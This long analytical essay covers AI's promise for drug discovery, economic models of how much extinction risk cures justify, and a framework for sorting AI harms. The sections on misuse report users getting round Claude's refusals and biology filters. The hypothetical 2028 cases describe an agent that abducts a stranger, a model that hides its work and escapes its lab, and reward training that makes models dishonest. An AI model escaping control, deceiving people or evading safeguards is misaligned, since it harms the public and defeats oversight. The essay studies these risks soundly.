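Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, started out as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

Amodei had given his reasons in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In it he imagined AI that surpasses Nobel prizewinners in most fields and runs as millions of copies at once. He expected such AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years what would have taken human biologists 50 to 100.

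The prediction assumes that AI this capable is about to arrive. In 2024 Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from its arrival, but he now counts them from the present. The prediction also assumes that a shortage of good ideas does much to hold medicine back. Amodei argued that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, account for much of the progress in biology, and that talented researchers could have made many of them years earlier.

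Clinical trials would also have to become much faster. Amodei responds that trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than old ones, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect the difference. When a drug works extremely well, researchers can show it sooner, as they did with the Covid vaccines in 2020.

This last assumption matters most for the timetable. According to ProMarket, developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose it takes 12, with 4 spent on discovery and 8 on trials and approval. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take 8 years. For a drug that nobody has thought of yet to reach patients within 5 years, AI would have to speed up the trials as well.

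### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, is the best-known success of AI in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape partly by comparing the protein with related ones in other species. If two distant points on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the chain folds, because a change at one point needs a matching change at the other. AlphaFold learned to turn these patterns into a three-dimensional shape from more than 100,000 structures scientists had already worked out. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

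Drug designers use a protein's predicted shape to look for a pocket where a small molecule could attach and stop the protein from working. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and researchers have used it to look for drug targets for malaria and leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies, according to *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine*.

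But a protein's shape does not show whether blocking it will help a patient. Isomorphic Labs, which builds on AlphaFold, has raised at least $7.7 billion and has not yet tested a drug in people.

### The trial of rentosertib

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but rarely stop it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Singh reports that this took 18 months, compared with the usual three to four years.

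Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 adults to four groups of about equal size. Three groups took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. All the participants continued their usual treatment. The trial lasted 12 weeks and mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as well tolerated, with rare side effects that included liver damage and diarrhoea.

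The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

That is an encouraging result for a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had only about 18 people. If one reading rose by 500 millilitres, perhaps because the patient blew harder the second time, the group's average would rise by about 28 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

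A larger trial should settle the matter. It began in September 2026 and aims to follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The doctor leading it told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years if all goes well, so patients outside trials will probably not get the drug before late 2029.

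### How many AI drugs have worked

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). At least two such drugs have reached phase 3, the large final trials that regulators require. Rentosertib has just started phase 3, and zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has finished it.

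In two trials, 33% and 25% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027, so the first approval may be only months away.

Whether that would count as a triumph for AI depends on the definition. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug as designed with AI, but doctors could already prescribe another company's pill that blocks the same protein. AI helped make a better molecule using an approach already known to work. With rentosertib, AI also chose the target, which is a harder test.

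But counting only new drugs leaves out new uses for old ones. In 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to search medical papers for existing drugs that might help against Covid. The company suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill, and later trials confirmed that it worked.

Earlier stages provide a larger sample. Companies had put 75 AI-discovered drugs into human trials by 2023, and 67 were still in trials that year, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and nearly 90% of the drugs that completed it succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% of drugs in the past. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, only about 40% succeeded, much the same as in the past.

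*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the difference. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs it without harm, and AI is good at designing molecules. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether the target drives the disease, and AI has not yet made researchers much better at judging that. Some critics add that many AI companies chose well-understood targets, which makes a safe molecule easier to find.

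Better molecules still help more drugs reach phase 3. If 50% of ordinary drugs pass phase 1 and 40% of those pass phase 2, then 20% reach phase 3. If 85% passed phase 1 instead, 34% would reach phase 3, even with no improvement in phase 2. Phase 2 success may be improving too. PYMNTS reports that 45% of drugs from AI-based companies now advance from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, though the data are limited.

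*AI in Drug Discovery* also lists several clear failures from 2023 and 2024, including a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that showed little benefit. Drugs often fail, so this doesn't count heavily against AI. But nothing so far comes close to curing most major diseases. The best argument for Amodei's prediction is that AI has improved enormously since companies designed the drugs now in trials.

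### Why testing has become the bottleneck

If AI makes ideas easier to produce, researchers will have more of them than they can test. Clinical trials are already the slowest and most expensive part of developing a drug. For cancer drugs, the three phases take an average of 10.8 years and cost about $671 million, including failures, and fewer than one drug in 20 passes all three, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. A company that used AI to design ten times as many drugs could still afford to test only a few of them.

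Drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that companies put forward, according to Emirates 24|7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* If AI could raise that to 24% by identifying failures in advance, companies could produce twice as many medicines from the same number of trials.

Some start-ups are trying to do this by simulating trials on virtual patients. One of them, BioinvestGPT, sent Reuters its predictions for several large trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so it will take many more predictions to show that the method works.

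Investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, but the consultancy McKinsey found that it was still concentrated on designing molecules, where AI already works best, rather than on trials. ProMarket argues that this is a mistake even for investors, because competition among the many companies that can now design molecules will drive down profits. If that is right, investors should eventually move money towards trials out of self-interest.

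### Diseases that do not pay

Self-interest is less likely to help people who have no money. Takeda bought zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, for $4 billion and thinks its revenue could peak at $3 billion to $6 billion. Psoriasis can make life miserable but seldom kills. Malaria killed about 608,000 people in 2022, most of them children in sub-Saharan Africa, according to BioWorld's *ABL Bio's Grabody lands second $2.6B deal, this time with Lilly*. Few of their families could pay much for a drug. A company that uses AI to find the most profitable disease will choose psoriasis over malaria.

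The same article reports that a new malaria treatment succeeded in phase 3 trials. Novartis developed it with Medicines for Malaria Venture, a nonprofit funded by governments and foundations. Companies will work on diseases of the poor if someone else provides the money.

Treatments that nobody can patent have a similar problem, even in rich countries. In 2020, a publicly funded British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, cut deaths by about a third among Covid patients on ventilators. No company would have made much money from proving this, since any manufacturer could sell the drug. AI that reads the whole medical literature may find many such uses for old drugs, but someone would still have to pay for trials to test them.

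Prevention is unprofitable for a different reason. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. A company that takes 5 years to show that a drug helps people with advanced cancer has up to 15 years left to sell it without competition, but one that takes 15 years to show that a pill prevents cancer has at most 5. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies favour trials in patients who are likely to die soon, where results come faster. AI that speeds up the search for a molecule does little to shorten this delay, because most of it comes from waiting to see who falls ill.

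### Paying in advance for a vaccine

Donors can create a market where none exists. In an advance market commitment, they promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody makes one that meets their standards. Companies compete to supply it, and the donors pay nothing if all of them fail.

The main test of the idea was a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion. Companies that joined agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they got an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses, to help pay for new factories.

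Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in 2020. Three vaccines had qualified, and health workers had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The donors' commitment works out to about $2,100 per life saved, not counting what the international vaccine fund Gavi and the countries themselves paid towards the basic price.

Two of the three vaccines were already close to completion in 2009, so the scheme is better evidence that advance commitments expand manufacturing than that they lead to new vaccines. The children might eventually have received the vaccine without the scheme, but pneumococcal vaccine spread through poor countries faster than rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. A similar promise to buy a better tuberculosis vaccine would give AI companies a reason to work on tuberculosis, and they might accept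 a smaller sum if AI reduced the cost of invention.

### When the same research could make a weapon

Knowledge of how a virus evades the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic included five cases of this dual-use problem in its September report on misuse. It believes no other company had published such evidence about its own products.

In one case, an online service gave dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, hidden access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer them. One project involved changes to a virus that could make it more harmful, which researchers sometimes make to prepare for natural outbreaks. When Claude refused a request, the service sent it to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

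In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, and the company judged that they helped mostly with clerical work. A third user got a much more capable model to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker, although the same knowledge could help someone make one stronger. The remaining two cases involved toxins.

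Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it reports no injuries. The scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. So the cases show that people with access to laboratories want AI for dangerous work and will evade restrictions to get it, but not that anyone is building a weapon.

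Stricter filters reduce this danger but also hinder some medical research. If one biologist in 10,000 were dangerous, a filter that blocked 99% of dangerous biologists and 1% of honest ones would block about 100 honest biologists for each dangerous one. Anthropic's newest models restrict a wide range of biology questions, so some researchers looking for cures already get less help than the models could give.

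### How much risk a cure is worth

Economists have tried to calculate how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a simple model in which using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but adds a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Jones made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

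Another year of AI is worth the risk if the gain exceeds the expected loss. For that year and every later one, the gain is 10% of a year's consumption and the loss is a 1% chance of losing a year of life. The gain and loss are equal when people value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. Americans now value a year of life at $250,000, about six times their yearly consumption of $40,000, so they should use the AI. But the ratio rises as they get richer, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

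How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With γ at 1, people keep wanting to consume more, and the ratio reaches ten only when consumption is 55 times today's level. Getting there takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, for any γ in Jones's examples.

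A second model treats AI as a single gamble and adds longer lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, everyone may die immediately. If they survive, consumption grows faster and the death rate may halve, so that people live to 200 on average. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, doubled lifespan |
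|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because the wellbeing that consumption can provide is limited. Longer life has no such limit, and it offsets the risk directly because both affect life expectancy.

We can check the size of this effect by hand. Jones assumes that the value of the future shrinks by 2% a year, 1% because people care less about later years and 1% because they may die. A life worth 1 every year is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, in total. If the death rate halves, the value shrinks by 1.5% a year and the total rises to about 67. A 75% chance of 67 is worth 50, so people would accept a 25% risk for the longer life alone.

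Medicine is therefore central to the case for taking large risks with AI. In the surveys mentioned earlier, many AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. If those outcomes meant extinction and γ is 2, a 10% risk would be acceptable in exchange for doubled lifespans but not for faster growth. So far, the only evidence that AI will come close to doubling lifespans is predictions.

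Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility that waiting for safety research would lower the risk, and that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it would also prevent all future generations.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, goes further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine changes radically.

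Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

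The choice is usually between building powerful AI now and building it later, and in Bostrom's models some delay is worthwhile if research is making AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and another year of work would reduce it to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, an improvement of one fortieth. But people in Bostrom's model have 40 years left on average, so one in 40 dies each year. Those deaths would cancel out the gain from waiting, so it would be time to launch.

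That death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, less than 1% of the population. Bostrom's simplification gives everyone the same chance of dying in any year, although most people alive today will die decades from now. With a realistic death rate, and research that kept cutting the risk by a tenth each year, it would be better to wait until the risk was below 10%.

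In a more detailed version, Bostrom recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because safety research should go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also points out that people's interests differ, since an 80-year-old with heart failure may not survive a ten-year delay that a healthy 20-year-old could easily wait out. So even people who all want cures have competing interests in how fast AI should develop.

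The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this way of thinking alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number who might live in the future. He also doubts that most people would accept a 95% risk of death in 2030, or even a 1% risk, for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

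Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations, and he warns that the paper alone does not imply any particular policy. Governments also rarely give much weight to people who will live centuries from now. But the objection about consent does not depend on future people. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is clearly a good idea, so Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the absence of consent from his argument harder to ignore.

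Jones and Bostrom also both treat the cures and the danger as coming from the same AI. But AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and could not take over anything, and the AI behind rentosertib was similarly specialised. Bostrom accepts that if weaker or more specialised AI produced effective treatments for ageing, it would make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence. Medical benefits are therefore a strong reason to build AI for biology, but they are a strong reason to hurry towards superintelligence only if specialised systems cannot produce the cures.

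### Why benefits do not settle which threat is larger

These calculations depend on the total risk, regardless of its source. Suppose people would accept a 29% chance of extinction in return for longer lives, and the actual chance is 20%. They should go ahead whether 15 of those 20 percentage points come from someone using AI to start a pandemic and 5 from AI pursuing its own ends, or the other way round.

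Large benefits weaken the cynical view in one respect, because they show that buyers of AI want some of the same things. But a government can fund cancer research while spying on its opponents, and curing patients does not protect them from the police. A cure for cancer also would not make an AI system more likely to have the goals its developers intended.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build and govern it. That makes the source of the danger more important, because human misuse and AI takeover need different remedies. However many lives AI saves, people still have to compare the two threats directly to decide how much to spend on each remedy.

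## Sorting the cases that belong to both threats

In many disputed cases, an AI system did something a person didn't want because of what that person had rewarded, allowed or failed to check. Both sides can cite such cases as evidence. We can sort most of them by considering whether the harm would remain if the AI obeyed perfectly (the obedience test) or if the people running it meant well (the intentions test). But the results depend on what counts as obeying, and a record that lists only one cause will often be wrong.

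### How rewards for success can make a model dishonest

A company can make its AI dishonest by rewarding whatever sells, even if it never asks for lies. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Under instructions to stay truthful, the models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories.

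A model wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or story. Another AI model played twenty people, each with a different life story, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

Finally, they tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not affected the model's success.

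| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the false claims were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the listing did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

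False claims became more common in five of the six rows, but their connection with success is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49.

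The results also changed with the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by life story, misleading sales claims still increased, but disinformation in the election task did not increase on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But a real customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, which the simulation doesn't model. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding success can make a model less honest, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens in real markets.

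If a shop used such a model, the answer to both tests would be "no". A model that followed its instructions would not have invented the silicone, and a seller who cared about buyers would have checked the pitches. The harm therefore needed both a disobedient model and a careless seller. But if the seller later notices the false claims and keeps the model because sales are up, the model is then doing what its owner wants. The harm has become human-directed, although the pitches haven't changed. Someone recording the case in its first week might therefore blame the AI, but would blame the shop a year later.

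### The flattering update of GPT-4o

Something similar happened to a real product after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI said it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI, one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened another that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The company had no test specifically for flattery at that stage.

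OpenAI did not want the model to flatter users, so a model that did what the company wanted would not have caused the problem. A developer that put users' wellbeing first would probably have investigated the testers' doubts before releasing the update. The problem again required both failures, though the human one was mild negligence that OpenAI corrected quickly.

The quick withdrawal also shows that commercial pressure can discourage flattery as well as encourage it. Users rewarded flattery in individual answers, but many disliked it once they saw the pattern, and their complaints embarrassed the company. That correction depended on the flattery being obvious, and a model that flattered people more skilfully could have kept its high ratings for much longer.

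### High prices without a conspiracy

Pricing software creates a different difficulty, because it can harm customers while doing exactly what its owners asked. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. Each program received the previous round's prices and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs could not message each other and were not told to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level.

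They did this by punishing price cuts. When one program lowered its price, the other lowered its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. To see why this works, suppose each seller earns $10 a day at the high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $16 on the first day, but the resulting price war reduces its earnings to $4 a day for the next five days. It makes $36 over the six days instead of the $60 it would have made by keeping its price high.

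Language models need much less practice than Calvano's programs, which took so many rounds to learn this that the result was easy to dismiss as a laboratory curiosity. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a simulated market. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went, though none of the instructions mentioned collusion.

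There is also some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The software did what the sellers told it to do, and customers still paid too much. A seller who cared about customers as much as about itself would not have told a program to pursue profit alone, so the harm is human-directed under the intentions test's demanding standard. Many readers will find that harsh, because wanting a profit is normal and none of the sellers conspired. If "meaning well" required only honest trading within the law, the case would be structural.

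An incident tracker would probably misclassify it in another way. Because no human planned to fix prices, the obvious labels are "AI" and "unintentional", which suggest that a machine escaped its owners' control. Competition law has a related problem, since courts in the United States and Europe generally look for an agreement between companies, which these programs may never make.

### Agents that their owners only partly direct

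Obedience becomes harder to define as people give agents broader instructions. Four imagined cases, all set in 2028, show the difficulty.

In the first case, a financial firm gives a trading system a fixed sum of money and free access to the market. The system can also read much of the firm's internal data, and it learns to trade ahead of the firm's own customers, which is illegal. A person reviews the trades but looks only for obvious problems. The system has followed its instructions, because the firm told it how much to spend but not how to make money. Whether it did what the managers wanted depends on what they would have done if they had known. If they would have stopped the trading, the harm required both an unwanted strategy and a careless firm. If they would have let it continue, the harm is human-directed.

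In the second case, an armed group wants to force a government to release a prisoner. It tells an AI agent to draw up a plan, keep it secret and present it before acting. To check whether a kidnapping would work, the agent tricks a stranger into a rented room and locks the door. It then reports that the plan is feasible. The group decides the plan is too risky and deletes the agent, without knowing that anyone is in the room. The group is malicious, but it did not order this abduction. Better intentions in the group or better obedience from the agent would have prevented it. A tracker would probably record the case as terrorism and leave out what the agent did on its own.

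In the third case, a laboratory's safety team tests its safeguards by asking an unfinished model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model hides its work, gets past the barriers and escapes. It did what the request literally said, and the team meant well, so this would count as structural harm if the two tests were applied literally. That is plainly wrong, because the team wanted to find out whether the model could escape and did not want it to. Obedience has to mean doing what people want, not what they typed, which makes this autonomy harm.

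The Hugging Face break-in looks similar, but OpenAI had been careless, so that case needed both failures.

In the fourth case, developers tell a system to choose its own goals. It starts by making money and improving its reliability, with their approval. After a few months it rarely consults them, and they no longer understand what it is doing, but it pays their company well and they keep quiet. Eventually it controls most of the world's capital.

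Those developers wanted a system that would stop following them, so it is hard to say when it disobeyed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where its goals keep matching theirs as they change their minds. The developers' system had at most static alignment. The final disaster required both irresponsible developers and a system without dynamic alignment, because more responsible developers would have stopped the system long before, and a dynamically aligned system would have stopped when the developers no longer wanted what it was doing.

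These cases suggest that a system's independence does not reliably show who caused the harm. The trading system in the first case might run unsupervised for years and still do just what a greedy firm hoped it would.

### When solving one threat feeds the other

So far, giving AI better intentions or making it more obedient has usually helped without making anything else worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma in which that is no longer true: misaligned AI far more capable than people may take control from them, while aligned AI serves whoever controls it, perhaps against everyone else.

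They argue that the danger from aligned AI depends on whom the system is aligned with, so it does not follow from the meaning of alignment alone. A system aligned only with a company's directors has no reason to protect anybody else, while one aligned with every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody outside the group to exploit.

Aligning AI with everyone, a good answer in principle, is hard in practice because people want incompatible things. The system would need a rule for deciding between an employer and a striker, or between two countries that claim the same island, and somebody would have to write that rule. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise another practical problem: whoever can retrain a system can change which group it serves, and a small amount of further training can undo much of a current model's safety training.

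Their case against current techniques starts with learning from feedback, in which people or another AI model compare a system's answers and developers train it towards the better ones. Developers usually want the system to be helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, but helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to a criminal who gets past the refusals. A model without any feedback training would be hard to direct towards a complicated crime. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, one version of this technique, acknowledged that their method could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

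In another technique, representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. The same method can make a model more deceptive or more inclined to seek power.

Who can misuse these techniques depends on their access to the model:

- Any user can try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.
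- A customer can retrain a model if the developer sells that service. OpenAI's service refused El and Zou's election material, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.
- Changing a model's internal activity requires a copy of the model itself. Its developers have one, and so does anyone who steals it or downloads a model that the developer has published.

A model's developers, and anyone who can give them orders, have the most control over it and are also best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Most safety tests concentrate on outside users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want developers to test routinely for misuse by insiders and thieves as well.

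A well-aligned system could refuse to help a tyrant, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a highly capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. But many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or change its goals. Corrigibility protects people from a system with bad goals, but it also lets a tyrant remove a system's good goals. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early version of this conflict.

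Successful alignment can change which threat is larger. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a misaligned superintelligence has a 20% chance of taking over and an aligned one has a 5% chance of helping somebody seize power.

| Chance that developers succeed at alignment | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of seizure of power by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
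| 90% | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |

In this example, better alignment makes the world safer, but it also makes the cynical view more accurate. If the 5% were 30%, each improvement in alignment would raise the total risk. The argument for alignment research therefore depends partly on how well laws and rival institutions can restrain the people who would control the resulting AI.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their account of current techniques is speculative. They reason about what the techniques could do and do not measure how much they have helped anyone so far. Some measures avoid the dilemma. Slowing a race, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm should reduce both dangers. Research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour harder to change with unusual or hostile inputs, might also reduce both.

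Publishing powerful models is harder to judge. It lets independent researchers study them and stops a few companies from holding all the power, but it also removes most of the obstacles to misuse.

Incident records cannot show this connection. If a dictator used an obedient AI system to seize power, an incident tracker would list the event as misuse and leave out the alignment research that had made the system obedient.

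### Losing control without a rebellion

People might also lose control without a tyrant seizing power or a machine disobeying. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. It resembles the intelligence curse, in which rulers neglect people whose work they no longer need. The main difference is that in gradual disempowerment the rulers may eventually lose control too.

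The process would begin with ordinary decisions. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, then let it make business decisions because it is faster. AI produces more of what people read and watch, which gradually changes what they value. Governments use AI to run more of their offices.

Each of these changes makes the others easier. People without economic power have less influence over politics, and people surrounded by AI-made material may come to see handing over decisions to AI as normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent this loss of control, which they think could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

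The best objection is that selfishness should prevent it. Shareholders, directors and presidents like having power. If AI does what they want, they can ask it whether a proposed change would cost them their position, and refuse the change if it would. Some people might lose everything to others, but someone would still be in charge.

Supporters of the theory reply that anyone so careful could lose to less careful competitors. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as strong as possible, while a rival gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in control. If staying in control slows the rival down, the first company will drive it out of business.

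This fairly describes competitive pressure, but it does not show that the owners of the first company lose. They could let AI make every decision and still decide what to do with the profits, much as investors do with a fund manager. For the owners to lose too, either the AI would have to stop serving them, which is misalignment, or the courts and police would have to stop enforcing their property rights. The second could happen even if every system involved were obeying somebody.

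*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that these risks are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The factor of ten is only a guess, but it reasonably reflects that many paths to disempowerment first pass through one of the other two dangers.

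Jedlička (2026) raises a second objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, and they organise, protest and vote. Their theory leaves this out, so in it people drift towards disaster without serious opposition.

British history supports Jedlička here. People who are losing power tend to notice and fight. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how it spends them. Kings fought this loss of power to an institution, although it can look quiet now. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

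Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. Opposition needs some means of applying pressure. Workers can strike only while employers need them, so resistance would be most effective early, when the danger is least obvious.

By the two tests, gradual disempowerment starts as structural harm, because the AI systems follow instructions and well-meaning companies and governments adopt them for fear of falling behind. The harm becomes human-directed if the people who benefit understand the damage and block attempts to stop it.

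A standard classification can miss this change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) codes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no fixed answer to who is responsible. That coding fits the beginning of the process. But counting every unintentional harm as evidence of danger from AI itself would include a case in which no AI had disobeyed.

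### When separate harms make each other worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that happen together and make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no single power dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow and that no AI has limitless ambitions. He asks whether AI could still lead to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

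His answer is that it could, because some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. He describes four ways this might happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid did to hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

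Harm that depends on both threats can be counted twice. Suppose a country's emergency teams can handle 100 computer failures a week. Criminals using AI cause 60, and misaligned agents cause another 60. The teams could handle either group alone, but the two together leave 20 failures unfixed. Stopping the criminals would prevent all 20, and so would fixing the agents. If one researcher attributes the 20 to people and another attributes them to AI, both are right, but adding their figures would wrongly give 40.

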